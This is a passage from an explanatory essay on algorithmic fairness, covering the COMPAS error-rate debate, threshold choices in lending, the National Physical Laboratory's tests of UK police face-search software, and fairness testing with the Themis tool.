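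Neither side had miscalculated. Both used the same kind of table, but ProPublica grouped defendants by what they went on to do, and Northpointe grouped them by what the tool had predicted. Chouldechova's identity connects the two results by expressing the false positive rate as a product of three factors. For Black defendants, p/(1 − p) is 1.06, (1 − PPV)/PPV is 0.59 and the true positive rate is 72%, which gives a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants, the factors are 0.65, 0.69 and 52%, which gives 23%. With base rates this far apart and precision this close, some gap in error rates had to appear. Its size was partly a matter of choice, but Chouldechova calculated that if both groups had a precision of 59.1% and the false positive rate for Black defendants fell to the level for white defendants, the tool would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were rearrested, instead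 of 28%.

The choice of cut-off does not explain the gap either. Some critics said ProPublica should have counted only higher scores as predictions of reoffending, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance at a cut-off of 7 too. Among people who were not rearrested, the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. They were still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

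However, ProPublica made a mistake in building its two-year data set and included too large a share of people who had been rearrested, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

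*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), by Loi and Heitz, rightly criticises ProPublica for giving no reason to treat unequal error rates as discrimination.

### Error rates against a single threshold

Hardt and colleagues give a reason for caring about error rates, which is that equalizing them can shift the burden of uncertainty from borrowers to the lender. Suppose the lender's data are worse at identifying good borrowers in group B. Without a rule about groups, those borrowers bear the burden through wrongful refusals. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve as large a share of them as of good borrowers in group A, and it absorbs the losses from the resulting bad loans until it finds better information. This gives the lender an incentive to collect that information. Hardt and colleagues also stress that equalized odds, unlike demographic parity, always permits perfect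 prediction.

Their method adjusts a finished model by setting a different threshold for each group, and it may also need to make some decisions at random to satisfy equalized odds. Two applicants with the same score can then receive different decisions because they belong to different groups.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that equal error rates are the wrong requirement. It would have the decision maker estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. Error rates will usually still differ between groups, because they depend on how risk is spread within each group. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying. If most approved applicants in one group have a 95% chance and most in the other have a 78% chance, the second group will have more unpaid loans per approval, although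 everyone faced the same standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination would show in how the lender treats people close to the threshold, but error rates average over everyone, including people far from it.

Corbett-Davies and Goel work through an example using data from Broward County, where about 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. They suppose that society would detain people with at least a 25% risk of such an offence. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would then be to detain white defendants at 17% risk and Black defendants at 31%. The 2018 text prints these two figures the other way round, but the lower threshold has to apply to white defendants, as the paper's discussion assumes. Courts would detain some white defendants whose risk is below 25% and release some Black defendants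 whose risk is above it. If most victims of violence live in the same community as the offender, Black communities would suffer much of the harm from those releases.

They also doubt that unequal false positive rates are evidence of poor information. On a standard measure of how well scores rank people, where 0.5 is no better than chance, their predictions scored 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. They then blurred Black defendants' scores by averaging those of low-risk and high-risk people. The false positive rates became equal once the measure for Black defendants fell to 0.57. A developer could therefore equalize false positive rates by making the system worse. This is a serious objection to requiring equal false positive rates alone, but a weaker one to equalized odds, since blurring the scores would also change the true positive rate.

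Calibrated scores can also discriminate. A bank that wants to refuse Black applicants could score everyone by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of the same area default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank turns away good borrowers who live in risky areas. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. A calibration test would therefore be of little use here unless somebody also checked which information the model had ignored.

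Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues extended the argument in a 2023 version of the paper. They treat an algorithm as a policy and want designers to weigh its consequences directly, because formal criteria can leave every party worse off. They note that such criteria have appealed to legislators. A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have required equal error rates in pretrial risk tools.

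A single threshold is best for everyone only if the risk estimates are accurate and each kind of error does the same harm whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining a single parent may do more harm than detaining someone without children, and that a lender might use different standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. Anyone who makes a single threshold the requirement therefore has to justify it, just as they would have to justify equal opportunity.

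### The philosophical case for calibration

Some philosophers think calibration has a stronger claim to be the requirement than the other measures. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), by Robert Long, explains what goes wrong without it. Suppose a score is accurate for white defendants but overstates the risk of Black defendants by two points, and a court detains everyone who scores 8 or above. The court then detains Black defendants whose true score is 6 or above, while the threshold for white defendants is 8. That policy would be very hard to defend if it were written down, and the objection to it does not depend on base rates.

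In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Brian Hedden goes further and argues that of eleven proposed statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness. In his imaginary case, each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Nobody could predict better, and the room plays no part in the prediction. Hedden then supposes that the coins land heads in exactly the proportions given on their labels, and that the people are divided between the rooms as follows.

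| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

Although the base rates are equal, the algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria, including demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal precision. Hedden considers the algorithm plainly fair to everyone and concludes that none of the ten is a necessary condition of fairness.

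Hedden limits the conclusion to predictions and allows that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. Hedden also accepts that a violated criterion may be evidence of unfairness, and does not claim that calibration alone is enough. The example shows that an auditor can't infer a defect from an error-rate gap alone, but the gap in a real system may still be harmful. If thousands of people were assigned to two rooms at random, the rooms would have nearly the same mix of coins, so a large gap would need an explanation, and real groups did not form at random.

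*People are not coins* (2022) disputes the analogy between people and coins. Each coin carries its own probability, so the algorithm needs data about only one person. A lender's model instead bases its prediction about an applicant on what happened to other people who looked similar on paper. In their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers say that Hedden's argument therefore does not apply to most machine learning, and that it remains open whether the other criteria are necessary there. Hedden anticipates part of this reply, claiming that the same argument works for any calibrated algorithm that predicts, say, loan defaults, if people are then randomly assigned to the two rooms. But that version assumes the algorithm's probabilities are right for each individual, which a real lender cannot establish.

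*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) raises a different objection. Defenders of calibration often say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everybody, but Hu argues that every person belongs to many groups, and that a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. For example, COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven were rearrested less than half the time, compared with more than 60% of men with that score. A judge who knows that a seven means the same for Black and white defendants still does not know what it means for a Black woman. Developers cannot solve this problem by calibrating for every group, because one possible group consists of the people the system gets wrong, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for that group.

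Hu's objection undermines the idea that calibration guarantees something to each individual. Calibration by race or sex may still be worth requiring, since a court may have particular reasons to protect those groups. But those reasons come from history or law, not from the meaning of a score, and they could support a requirement about error rates just as well. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that people do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

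### Who bears each error

The dispute seems easier to resolve once it is clear who is harmed by each kind of error. ProPublica argued along these lines in its answer to Northpointe. Equal precision serves judges, who are the customers for COMPAS, but a defendant whom the tool has wrongly classed as a future criminal sees the matter very differently.

Chouldechova puts a size on that defendant's loss. Suppose a court gives the maximum penalty to everyone with a high-risk score and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is then

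(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates)

If penalties range from 0 to 12 months, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not. They have done nothing to deserve the difference, and equal precision does not compensate them for it. A false negative instead harms the victims of later crimes. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative does from 2.6 to 15 or more times as much harm as a false positive, so someone who thinks mainly of victims will worry more about the offenders the tool misses.

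The same formula can describe a benefit. American federal courts use another risk score to decide who should receive help in avoiding further offences. A high score brings support, so the people with a grievance are those the tool misses. In the care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a patient also loses by scoring too low.

In lending, a "positive" is an approval. A false negative harms an applicant who would have repaid but was refused, which is why equal opportunity compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay. A false positive costs the lender money, but it also harms the borrower, who faces fees and a damaged credit record. It is therefore unclear which group is wronged by the gap in false positive rates, 30% in group A against 8.6% in group B. Applicants in group A get more loans that they can't repay, and it is doubtful that equalising the rates by making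 150 more bad loans in group B would benefit that group. For this lender, equal opportunity is easier to justify than equalized odds.

Looking at who bears the errors narrows the choice, but somebody must still decide how much a wrongful detention counts against a crime, or a wrongly refused loan against a default. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that statistics about an algorithm can capture such harms, because their relationship with what happens to people is at best "nebulous". That is a good reason to check outcomes directly. If an auditor finds that outcomes are unequal, error rates are still useful for working out whether the model contributed.

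### When base rates explain the gap

A lender might accept all this and reply that it approves twice as many people in group A because twice as many would repay. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend this position for accurate risk scores. They agree that differences in reoffending result from past social and economic discrimination, but consider it misleading to call an algorithm unfair "for accurately identifying existing statistical patterns". If the requirement is to predict repayment and apply the same standard to everyone, a gap in approvals that follows from true base rates is not a defect.

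That defence fails if the base rates are wrong. COMPAS studies measure arrests, but the court cares about crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that put the share of crimes cleared by police at 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended. If police catch offenders in one group more often, that group's base rate will look too high relative to other groups, and the error rates and calibration will be misleading. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They cite evidence that it affects arrests for violent crime less than drug arrests.

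They are more confident about lending, where they say the recorded outcome, failure to pay, is exactly the event of interest. But a label may record only whether a borrower ever fell 90 days behind, which is not the same as failing to pay. Suppose the table's figures come from such a label, and 100 of the 640 group B applicants who were refused and labelled bad risks would have repaid in full. The group then contains 400 good borrowers, not 300. The lender approved 240 of them, so the group's true positive rate is 60%, not 80%. The model therefore fails equal opportunity, although it passes when the rates are calculated from the recorded labels.

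The case for a group requirement is stronger when a system's scores systematically underestimate a group. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) models a lender whose scores have this error. The lender makes fewer loans to the group than would maximize its own profit. Rules that raise the group's selection rate, such as demographic parity or equal opportunity, therefore help in more cases than they would if the scores were accurate.

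Base rates can also be accurate but result from injustice. For example, fewer people in group B might repay because employers have long paid them less. Better labels would not change that repayment rate. Hedden suggests that the remedy may then lie outside the predictive algorithm, in tax policy or in different thresholds for different groups. Someone who wants the lender to help correct the injustice is asking for a different requirement, and doesn't need to find an error in the model to ask for it.

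A lender that relies on base rates must also show how it knows them, since it has no outcomes for the applicants it refused.

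## Measuring the disparity at the setting in use

Before a real lender can estimate the rates in the loan table, it has to set the threshold, because a model has no error rates until someone decides which scores lead to approval. It also has to choose a population, such as everyone who applied last year, and a ground truth, the record it will treat as the right answer in each case. It should state how large a gap between groups would matter before it calculates one, since anyone who already knows the gap can set the limit just above it.

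A lender can estimate how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid by lending to a few of them at random. Suppose it lends to 70 of the 700 applicants it refused in group B, and six repay. Scaled up, that makes 60 good borrowers among the 700, which gives the true positive rate of 80% in the loan table. But because six is a small count, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 28 to 122 good borrowers refused, which puts the true positive rate between about 66% and 90%. If the lender had decided that a gap of five percentage points mattered, it still would not know whether it had one.

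British police met the same difficulties with the software that searches their national collection of custody photographs.

### The face search and the laboratory's test

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, can submit it as a "probe" image. The software scores each stored photograph for similarity to the probe and returns the best matches above the threshold, up to a maximum number. Officers then look through these candidates. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, reports in its *Summary* (2025) that forces run about 25,000 such searches a month with an algorithm from the company Cognitec.

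The ministry commissioned a test of the algorithm, reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It mixed these with about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, divided equally between women and men who were Asian, Black or white.

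The laboratory knew who was in every volunteer's picture, so its ground truth was reliable. In 3,513 searches, the reference set contained another photograph of the volunteer. The true positive rate is the share of these searches in which the software returned that photograph. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was absent from the reference set, so any candidate was a false match. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one candidate.

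With no threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even when the person being searched for is not in the database. The table shows the results at five thresholds.

| Threshold | True matches found: white | Asian | Black | False positive rate: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
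| 0.90 | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software found nearly every true match in all three groups, and the disparity was in the false matches. At 0.9, it made no false matches but missed 13% of true matches for Black volunteers, 9% for white volunteers and 2% for Asian volunteers. Raising the threshold had moved the disparity from false matches to misses, so an auditor who measured only false matches at 0.9 would not have found it.

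Error rates also differed between Black women and Black men. At a setting of 0.8, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.9, the software found 90% of true matches for Black women and 83% for Black men. The figures for Black people as a whole don't show either difference. The second difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the laboratory's test.

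### Who appears on the list

These rates classify searches by the demographic group of the person in the probe image. But a false match in a police search mainly harms someone else, whose old custody photograph turns up in the investigation of a crime they had nothing to do with. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also counted the top false candidates by group. Most belonged to the same group as the person in the probe image, so which groups are falsely matched depends on whom the police are searching for.

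At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of probes from the six groups, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates and white men 4%. The laboratory then weighted the probes to match recent arrests in those groups. White men accounted for 69% of the arrests but only 29% of the false candidates. Black women accounted for 1% of the arrests and 9% of the false candidates. Asian men accounted for 7% of the arrests and 27% of the false candidates.

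The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the probe images can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm does. Police could therefore change who is falsely matched by searching for different people, without changing the software. But the comparison with arrests shows that the algorithm also had a large effect, because far more of the false candidates would have been white men if they had matched the mix of people arrested.

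### Repeated searches and very small counts

The 3,914 searches without a true match came from only 401 volunteers, or about ten each. If a volunteer closely resembles someone in the reference set, several of that volunteer's photographs are likely to produce a false match. The searches are therefore not independent, and treating them as if they were would make the results look more certain than they are.

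The size of this effect can be estimated. For n independent searches with a false positive rate p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The overall rate at a setting of 0.8 was 2.7%. If the 3,914 searches had been independent, the standard error would be 0.26 percentage points. The National Physical Laboratory gives 0.5, about twice as much, which suggests that it allowed for the repeated use of the same people. Because the standard error doubles when the number of independent searches falls to a quarter, the 3,914 searches provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

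The white volunteers supplied about 1,600 of the searches, so their false positive rate of 0.04% amounts to roughly one false match. The standard error of that rate is also 0.04 percentage points, as it would be if one person accounted for all of the group's false matches.

Ratios based on such a count are unreliable. Wilding and Boffey write in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women at some settings. That matches the laboratory's figures at 0.8, which are 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. With one more false match among the white women, the ratio would have been about 50, and with one fewer it would have been infinite. The difference of nearly ten percentage points is much more reliable.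 The 95% interval for Black women runs from about 5% to 15%, and even its lower end is far above the rate for white women.

A count of zero is also uncertain. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. None of the 60 Black women in the test had a false match at 0.9, but the true share of Black women who would have one over a similar set of photographs could be as high as about 5%.

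The choice of denominator can make a small count look even smaller. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that ten of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras, which compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, were false. The false positive rate is 0.0003% when measured against the around three million faces scanned, but 0.5% of the alerts were false. The second figure will matter more to someone an officer has stopped. Ten false alerts are also too few to support much of a comparison between groups.

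### "Not statistically significant" as a pass mark

The laboratory used three alternative tests for calling a system equitable, and spelled them out in a companion study of the algorithm that the Home Office has bought as a replacement, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). A system passes if any one of these is true:

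- Performance does not vary between groups.
- The variation is not statistically significant.
- The variation is inconsequential for the people concerned in actual use.

A difference between groups is statistically significant, by the convention the laboratory follows, if one at least that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when the groups do not really differ. If a test fails to find a significant difference, the groups may be alike, or the test may have been too small to tell. When "not significant" is the pass mark, the system passes in both cases. This makes small tests easier to pass, and almost any system would pass with ten volunteers. The laboratory was aware of this and explains that testing fewer than 401 people would have made real differences harder to detect.

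The results for the replacement algorithm, from the company Idemia, show how large a disparity a test could still miss. The algorithm scores faces on a different scale, and at a threshold of 2010 its false positive rate was 6.6% for Black volunteers, 6.3% for Asian volunteers and 3.5% for white volunteers. The laboratory calculated a p-value of 0.088, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 9% of the time, so the variation was not statistically significant. Yet the rate for Black volunteers was nearly double the rate for white volunteers. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% interval for the difference between those two rates runs from slightly below zero to about 6.4 percentage points, so the data are as consistent with a serious disparity as with none.

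The verdict can also depend on how the analyst groups people. For the Cognitec algorithm, the laboratory compared white volunteers with Asian and Black volunteers combined. The same comparison for the Idemia algorithm at a threshold of 2010, calculated from the published averages and standard errors, gives a p-value of about 0.025, which would be significant. But the laboratory reports combined comparisons only where a test across all the groups has already found a significant difference, which guards against searching for a grouping that gives the desired answer. It also cleared the new algorithm based on higher thresholds, where the algorithm made no errors, rather than on the result at 2010.

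The same pass mark would be more troubling for the Cognitec algorithm at 0.85. The laboratory did not test the false match rates at that setting because it considered the variation too small to be statistically significant. But at a rate of 1.2% for Black women, 12 of every 1,000 searches for a Black woman who is not in the database would match her to someone else. The third test is whether that is inconsequential, which cannot be determined from a p-value.

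Running many significance tests makes the opposite error more likely. With six independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26% if no groups differ. The laboratory mentioned stricter methods but judged them unnecessary. That is reasonable for the gap in false matches between white volunteers and the others, where the p-value was below 0.001. The evidence for the gap in misses between Black and white volunteers at 0.9 is weaker, with a p-value of 0.033.

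A better pass mark requires the tester to show that the gap is small. The tester states the largest acceptable gap, and the system passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. An uncertain result then counts as a failure to show equality, so whoever wants approval has a reason to pay for a larger study. To show that the gap between Black and white volunteers at 2010 was within one percentage point, the laboratory would have needed more than 4,000 volunteers, even if it had observed no gap.

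### From the laboratory to real searches

The national database that police search is about 100 times as large as the laboratory's reference set, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. If every added photograph carried the same small, independent chance of a false match, the overall false positive rate at 0.85 would rise from 0.2% to about 19%. That assumption does not hold for real faces, but the calculation shows why police cannot assume that the laboratory's rate applies to their searches. The mix of people also differs, since the reference set had equal numbers from six groups, whereas white men dominate the arrest figures.

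The volunteers' photographs were also sharp and mostly well framed, while police often have only a blurred frame from a wall-mounted camera. The stored photographs can be poor too. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. The review counted 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches by Police Scotland in 2023–24.

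Nobody can turn that 2% into an error rate, because real searches have no independent ground truth. When a search produces no match, the person may be missing from the database, the picture may be too poor, or an officer may have rejected the right candidate. When an officer accepts a candidate, that judgement becomes the record, so a mistake shared by the software and the officer counts as a success. A force could get closer to the truth by following cases until other evidence, such as DNA, settled who the person was, but only some cases would have such evidence.

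### What the police did with the finding

Police chiefs learned of the disparity in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey obtained documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces. The council responded by ordering a higher threshold, which, according to its documents, significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

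The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many of the candidates the forces lost were correct. On the laboratory's photographs, even a threshold of 0.9 kept 92% of the true matches. If the same was true of police pictures, most of the lost leads were false and the forces had little to complain about. But if police pictures are much worse, true matches score lower, and the higher threshold may have hidden many real suspects. The council could have found out which was the case by checking a sample of the lost candidates against cases that police had since solved. Without such a check, neither "biased matches" nor "useful leads" adequately describes what the change removed.

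The Home Office summary refers to "the operational setting used by police" but gives no value, and Wilding and Boffey write that the ministry and the police chiefs refused to name the current threshold. According to the summary, the algorithm finds over 99% of true matches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the overall share was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, 99.0% at 0.8 and higher at lower thresholds. If the ministry took its figure from those results, the threshold was probably about 0.8 or lower, where the disparity in false matches was plain. The ministry nevertheless describes the algorithm as more likely to wrongly return people from some groups only "in a limited set of circumstances".

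The Home Office's main defence is that the software does not make the decisions. A trained user and an investigating officer must both examine any match and look for other evidence before acting. The Home Office says police have reissued their training and guidance to stress this. Any assessment should include these checks, but the laboratory left them out of its test, so its results don't show how many false matches the officers catch, or whether they catch them equally often for every group. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

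Other bodies could not examine the trade-off while it was happening. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the ministry and the police. Essex Police, by contrast, paused its live cameras after it identified possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

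### The inspection and the replacement

The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use this type of search, called retrospective facial recognition (RFR), and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some investigators did too little to confirm a match before acting on it, and in a small number of cases officers relied on results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some users submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces.

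These findings weaken the defence that officers check every match, but they do not measure how often the checks fail. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, says in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that the inspectors reported 291,341 police searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. If that share is comparable with the earlier ones, searches were returning possible matches more often than they did before the brief change in 2024.

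The Home Office's longer-term answer is the Idemia algorithm. On the same volunteers' photographs, the National Physical Laboratory found that every true match scored at least 3981 and no false match scored above 3051, so any threshold between those scores produced no errors for any group. This is a large improvement on the Cognitec algorithm, for which no threshold in the published results removed both kinds of error. In 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational tests early in 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) describes the algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias" and says forces will be able to introduce it from 2027.

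The claim "without bias" is stronger than the test can support. The laboratory used the same photographs to identify the safe range of thresholds and to report perfect results, and testing different people might narrow that range. A larger database will contain closer lookalikes, and poor pictures will lower the scores of true matches. If forces then find they are losing leads, they will have the same reason to lower the threshold as they had in 2024, and the gap between groups was visible again at a threshold of 2010. A test on real police pictures, at the threshold forces will use, would show much better what to expect.

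The government has announced rules that could require such tests. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent oversight body that could monitor compliance, enforce standards and, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a system. The Home Office also intends to make clear that police technology must undergo rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. The proposals do not yet specify how large a gap would fail the test, or at which threshold testers would measure it. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the new body in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but says the matters still undecided include who will judge whether the technology works and how the standards will emerge.

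## Testing software for unequal treatment

The National Physical Laboratory could count the face search's mistakes because it knew who was in every volunteer's photograph. That knowledge served as its test oracle, the means by which a tester judges whether an output is correct. The lender has no oracle for most of its decisions, because nobody can tell from an application form whether the applicant will repay.

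The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker analysed this difficulty in 1982, pointing out that people write many programs because they don't know the answers. Engineers now call it the oracle problem. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) explains that the term also covers cases where a way to check the output (an oracle) exists but takes too many resources to use.

### Comparing outputs with each other

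A tester who cannot judge one output may still know how two outputs should be related. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), which first appeared as a report in 1998, proposed making new test cases from ones that a program has apparently passed. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. The rule for how the output should change is called a metamorphic relation. For example, a tester who doesn't know what an applicant earns still knows that doubling the weekly pay should double the annual income.

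The method misses any mistake that affects both outputs consistently, as *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) warns. If a programmer types 50 instead of 52 into the code that converts weekly pay to annual income, doubling the pay still doubles the result, so the test still passes.

Most fairness testing relies on one metamorphic relation, that two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race or sex, should get the same decision. In what is often called a flip test, the tester submits an application, changes the attribute, resubmits it, and checks whether the decision changes. The tester doesn't need an oracle for either decision, because two different decisions break the rule regardless of which was right. The test is also the simplest case of the individual fairness that Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed, with the distance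 between the two applicants set at zero.

### Whose requirement the test checks

*Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, defines a fairness bug as an imperfection in software that causes "a discordance between the existing and required fairness conditions". According to the survey, the required conditions depend on the definition of fairness the developers have adopted. So if the lender's developers adopted equal opportunity, a gap in approval rates is not a fairness bug. An applicant or a regulator may reasonably object that the developers were not entitled to choose the definition.

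The choice of test can end up deciding the requirement. Most of the test generation techniques that Chen and colleagues list check what they call causal fairness, which is the flip test's rule. That rule is attractive partly because a computer can check it without true outcomes or a carefully chosen population. But how often the rule is tested and how easy it is to check have no bearing on whether it is the right requirement for a lender.

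### Themis

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, built a tool called Themis that generates such tests automatically. The user supplies the program, a list of its inputs with the values each can take, and the attributes to test. Themis then calculates two scores:

- The group score is the highest approval rate of any group minus the lowest. If a program approves 40% of older applicants and 30% of younger ones, the score is 10%.
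- The causal score is the share of possible inputs for which changing the attribute changes the decision.

Trying every possible input would take too long, so Themis samples them. For the causal score, it fills in an application at random, runs the program, and then tries other values of the protected attribute until the decision flips or no values remain. It stops sampling once the margin of error is small enough. The margin is the standard error of the share of applications that flipped, multiplied by a number that depends on the confidence the user wants, about 2.58 for 99%. If 10% of applications flip, a sample of about 240 gives a margin of five percentage points. If none flip, the margin is zero however few applications Themis has tried, so the tool also needs a minimum sample. Even 1,000 applications without a flip would leave room for a true share of about 0.3%.

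Themis can also search for the attributes, alone or in combination, whose scores exceed the user's limit. The number of combinations grows very quickly, but Themis can skip many of them because adding attributes to a set never lowers its score. Suppose changing sex alone flips 20% of decisions. A test that may change sex, race or both also flips those decisions, so its score is at least 20%. The group score cannot fall either, because when a group is divided, at least one part has an approval rate as high as the whole group's and at least one has a rate as low. Once a set exceeds the limit, Themis skips every larger set that contains it.

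This pruning cut the number of tests for group scores by a factor of 2,849 on average, but a few extreme cases raised that average sharply. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to extremes, was 151 for group scores and 26 for causal scores. The number of tests fell from about 7 million to 672 for one program but barely changed for another. Pruning helps most when a program discriminates heavily, because Themis reaches the limit with small sets.

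Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 models from eight systems. Some models used American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and others used German data to predict whether a person was a good credit risk. Twelve of the 20 came from methods designed to prevent discrimination. The table gives the scores of four models trained on the census data.

| Model | Race: group score | Race: causal score | Gender: group score | Gender: causal score |
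|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree designed to be fair by gender | 36.55% | 38.40% | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Naive Bayes classifier designed to be fair by race | 0.08% | 0.08% | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Logistic regression designed to be fair by gender | 2.10% | 2.25% | 3.80% | 3.80% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.02% | 2.80% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The decision tree nearly equalised its results for women and men, yet changing only the gender flipped more than one prediction in ten. It also treated races very differently, and the naive Bayes model had the reverse problem. One ordinary model had a causal score of 0.05% for race, but 98.1% when Themis could change both race and country of birth. The higher figure is partly a product of the definition, because an input counts if any alternative value flips its prediction, and an attribute with dozens of possible values offers many chances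 for a flip.

Galhotra and colleagues conclude that current methods for avoiding discrimination are insufficient. But those methods had mostly aimed at group fairness, which can require flips, as Hardt and colleagues' separate thresholds for two groups do. If the developers' requirement was equal rates, the 11.27% may be a result of meeting it rather than a fairness bug. The 36.55% gap by race is harder to excuse, because the developers had created or tolerated it while focusing on gender.

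### The loan model passes

The lender's model does not take group membership as an input, so its decision never changes when a tester switches an applicant from group A to group B. The causal score is therefore zero, even though the model approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

Themis would also give the model a group score of zero if it generated the applications itself. Galhotra and colleagues prove that, over all possible inputs, the group score cannot exceed the causal score. When the applications cover every possible combination, both groups contain the same incomes, savings and job histories in the same proportions, so approval rates can differ only if the program treats some otherwise identical applications differently. The 30-point gap arises because, among the lender's real applicants, the two groups give different answers on the form.

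Galhotra and colleagues call a score "apparent" when it covers only a limited population, such as a bank's customers. The lender's apparent group score is 30% and its apparent causal score is zero. Themis can calculate apparent scores only if someone supplies the population. Galhotra and colleagues consider these scores important, citing Amazon's choice of areas for free same-day delivery in 2016, which followed racial lines although the software did not explicitly consider race.

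*Software Fairness* (Brun and Meliou, 2018) describes a lender that approves only tall applicants of one race and only short applicants of another, so that the two biases cancel out. Suppose a different model approves only salaried applicants of one race and only self-employed applicants of another. Each group has 1,000 applicants, half of them salaried and half self-employed, and 80% of each half would repay.

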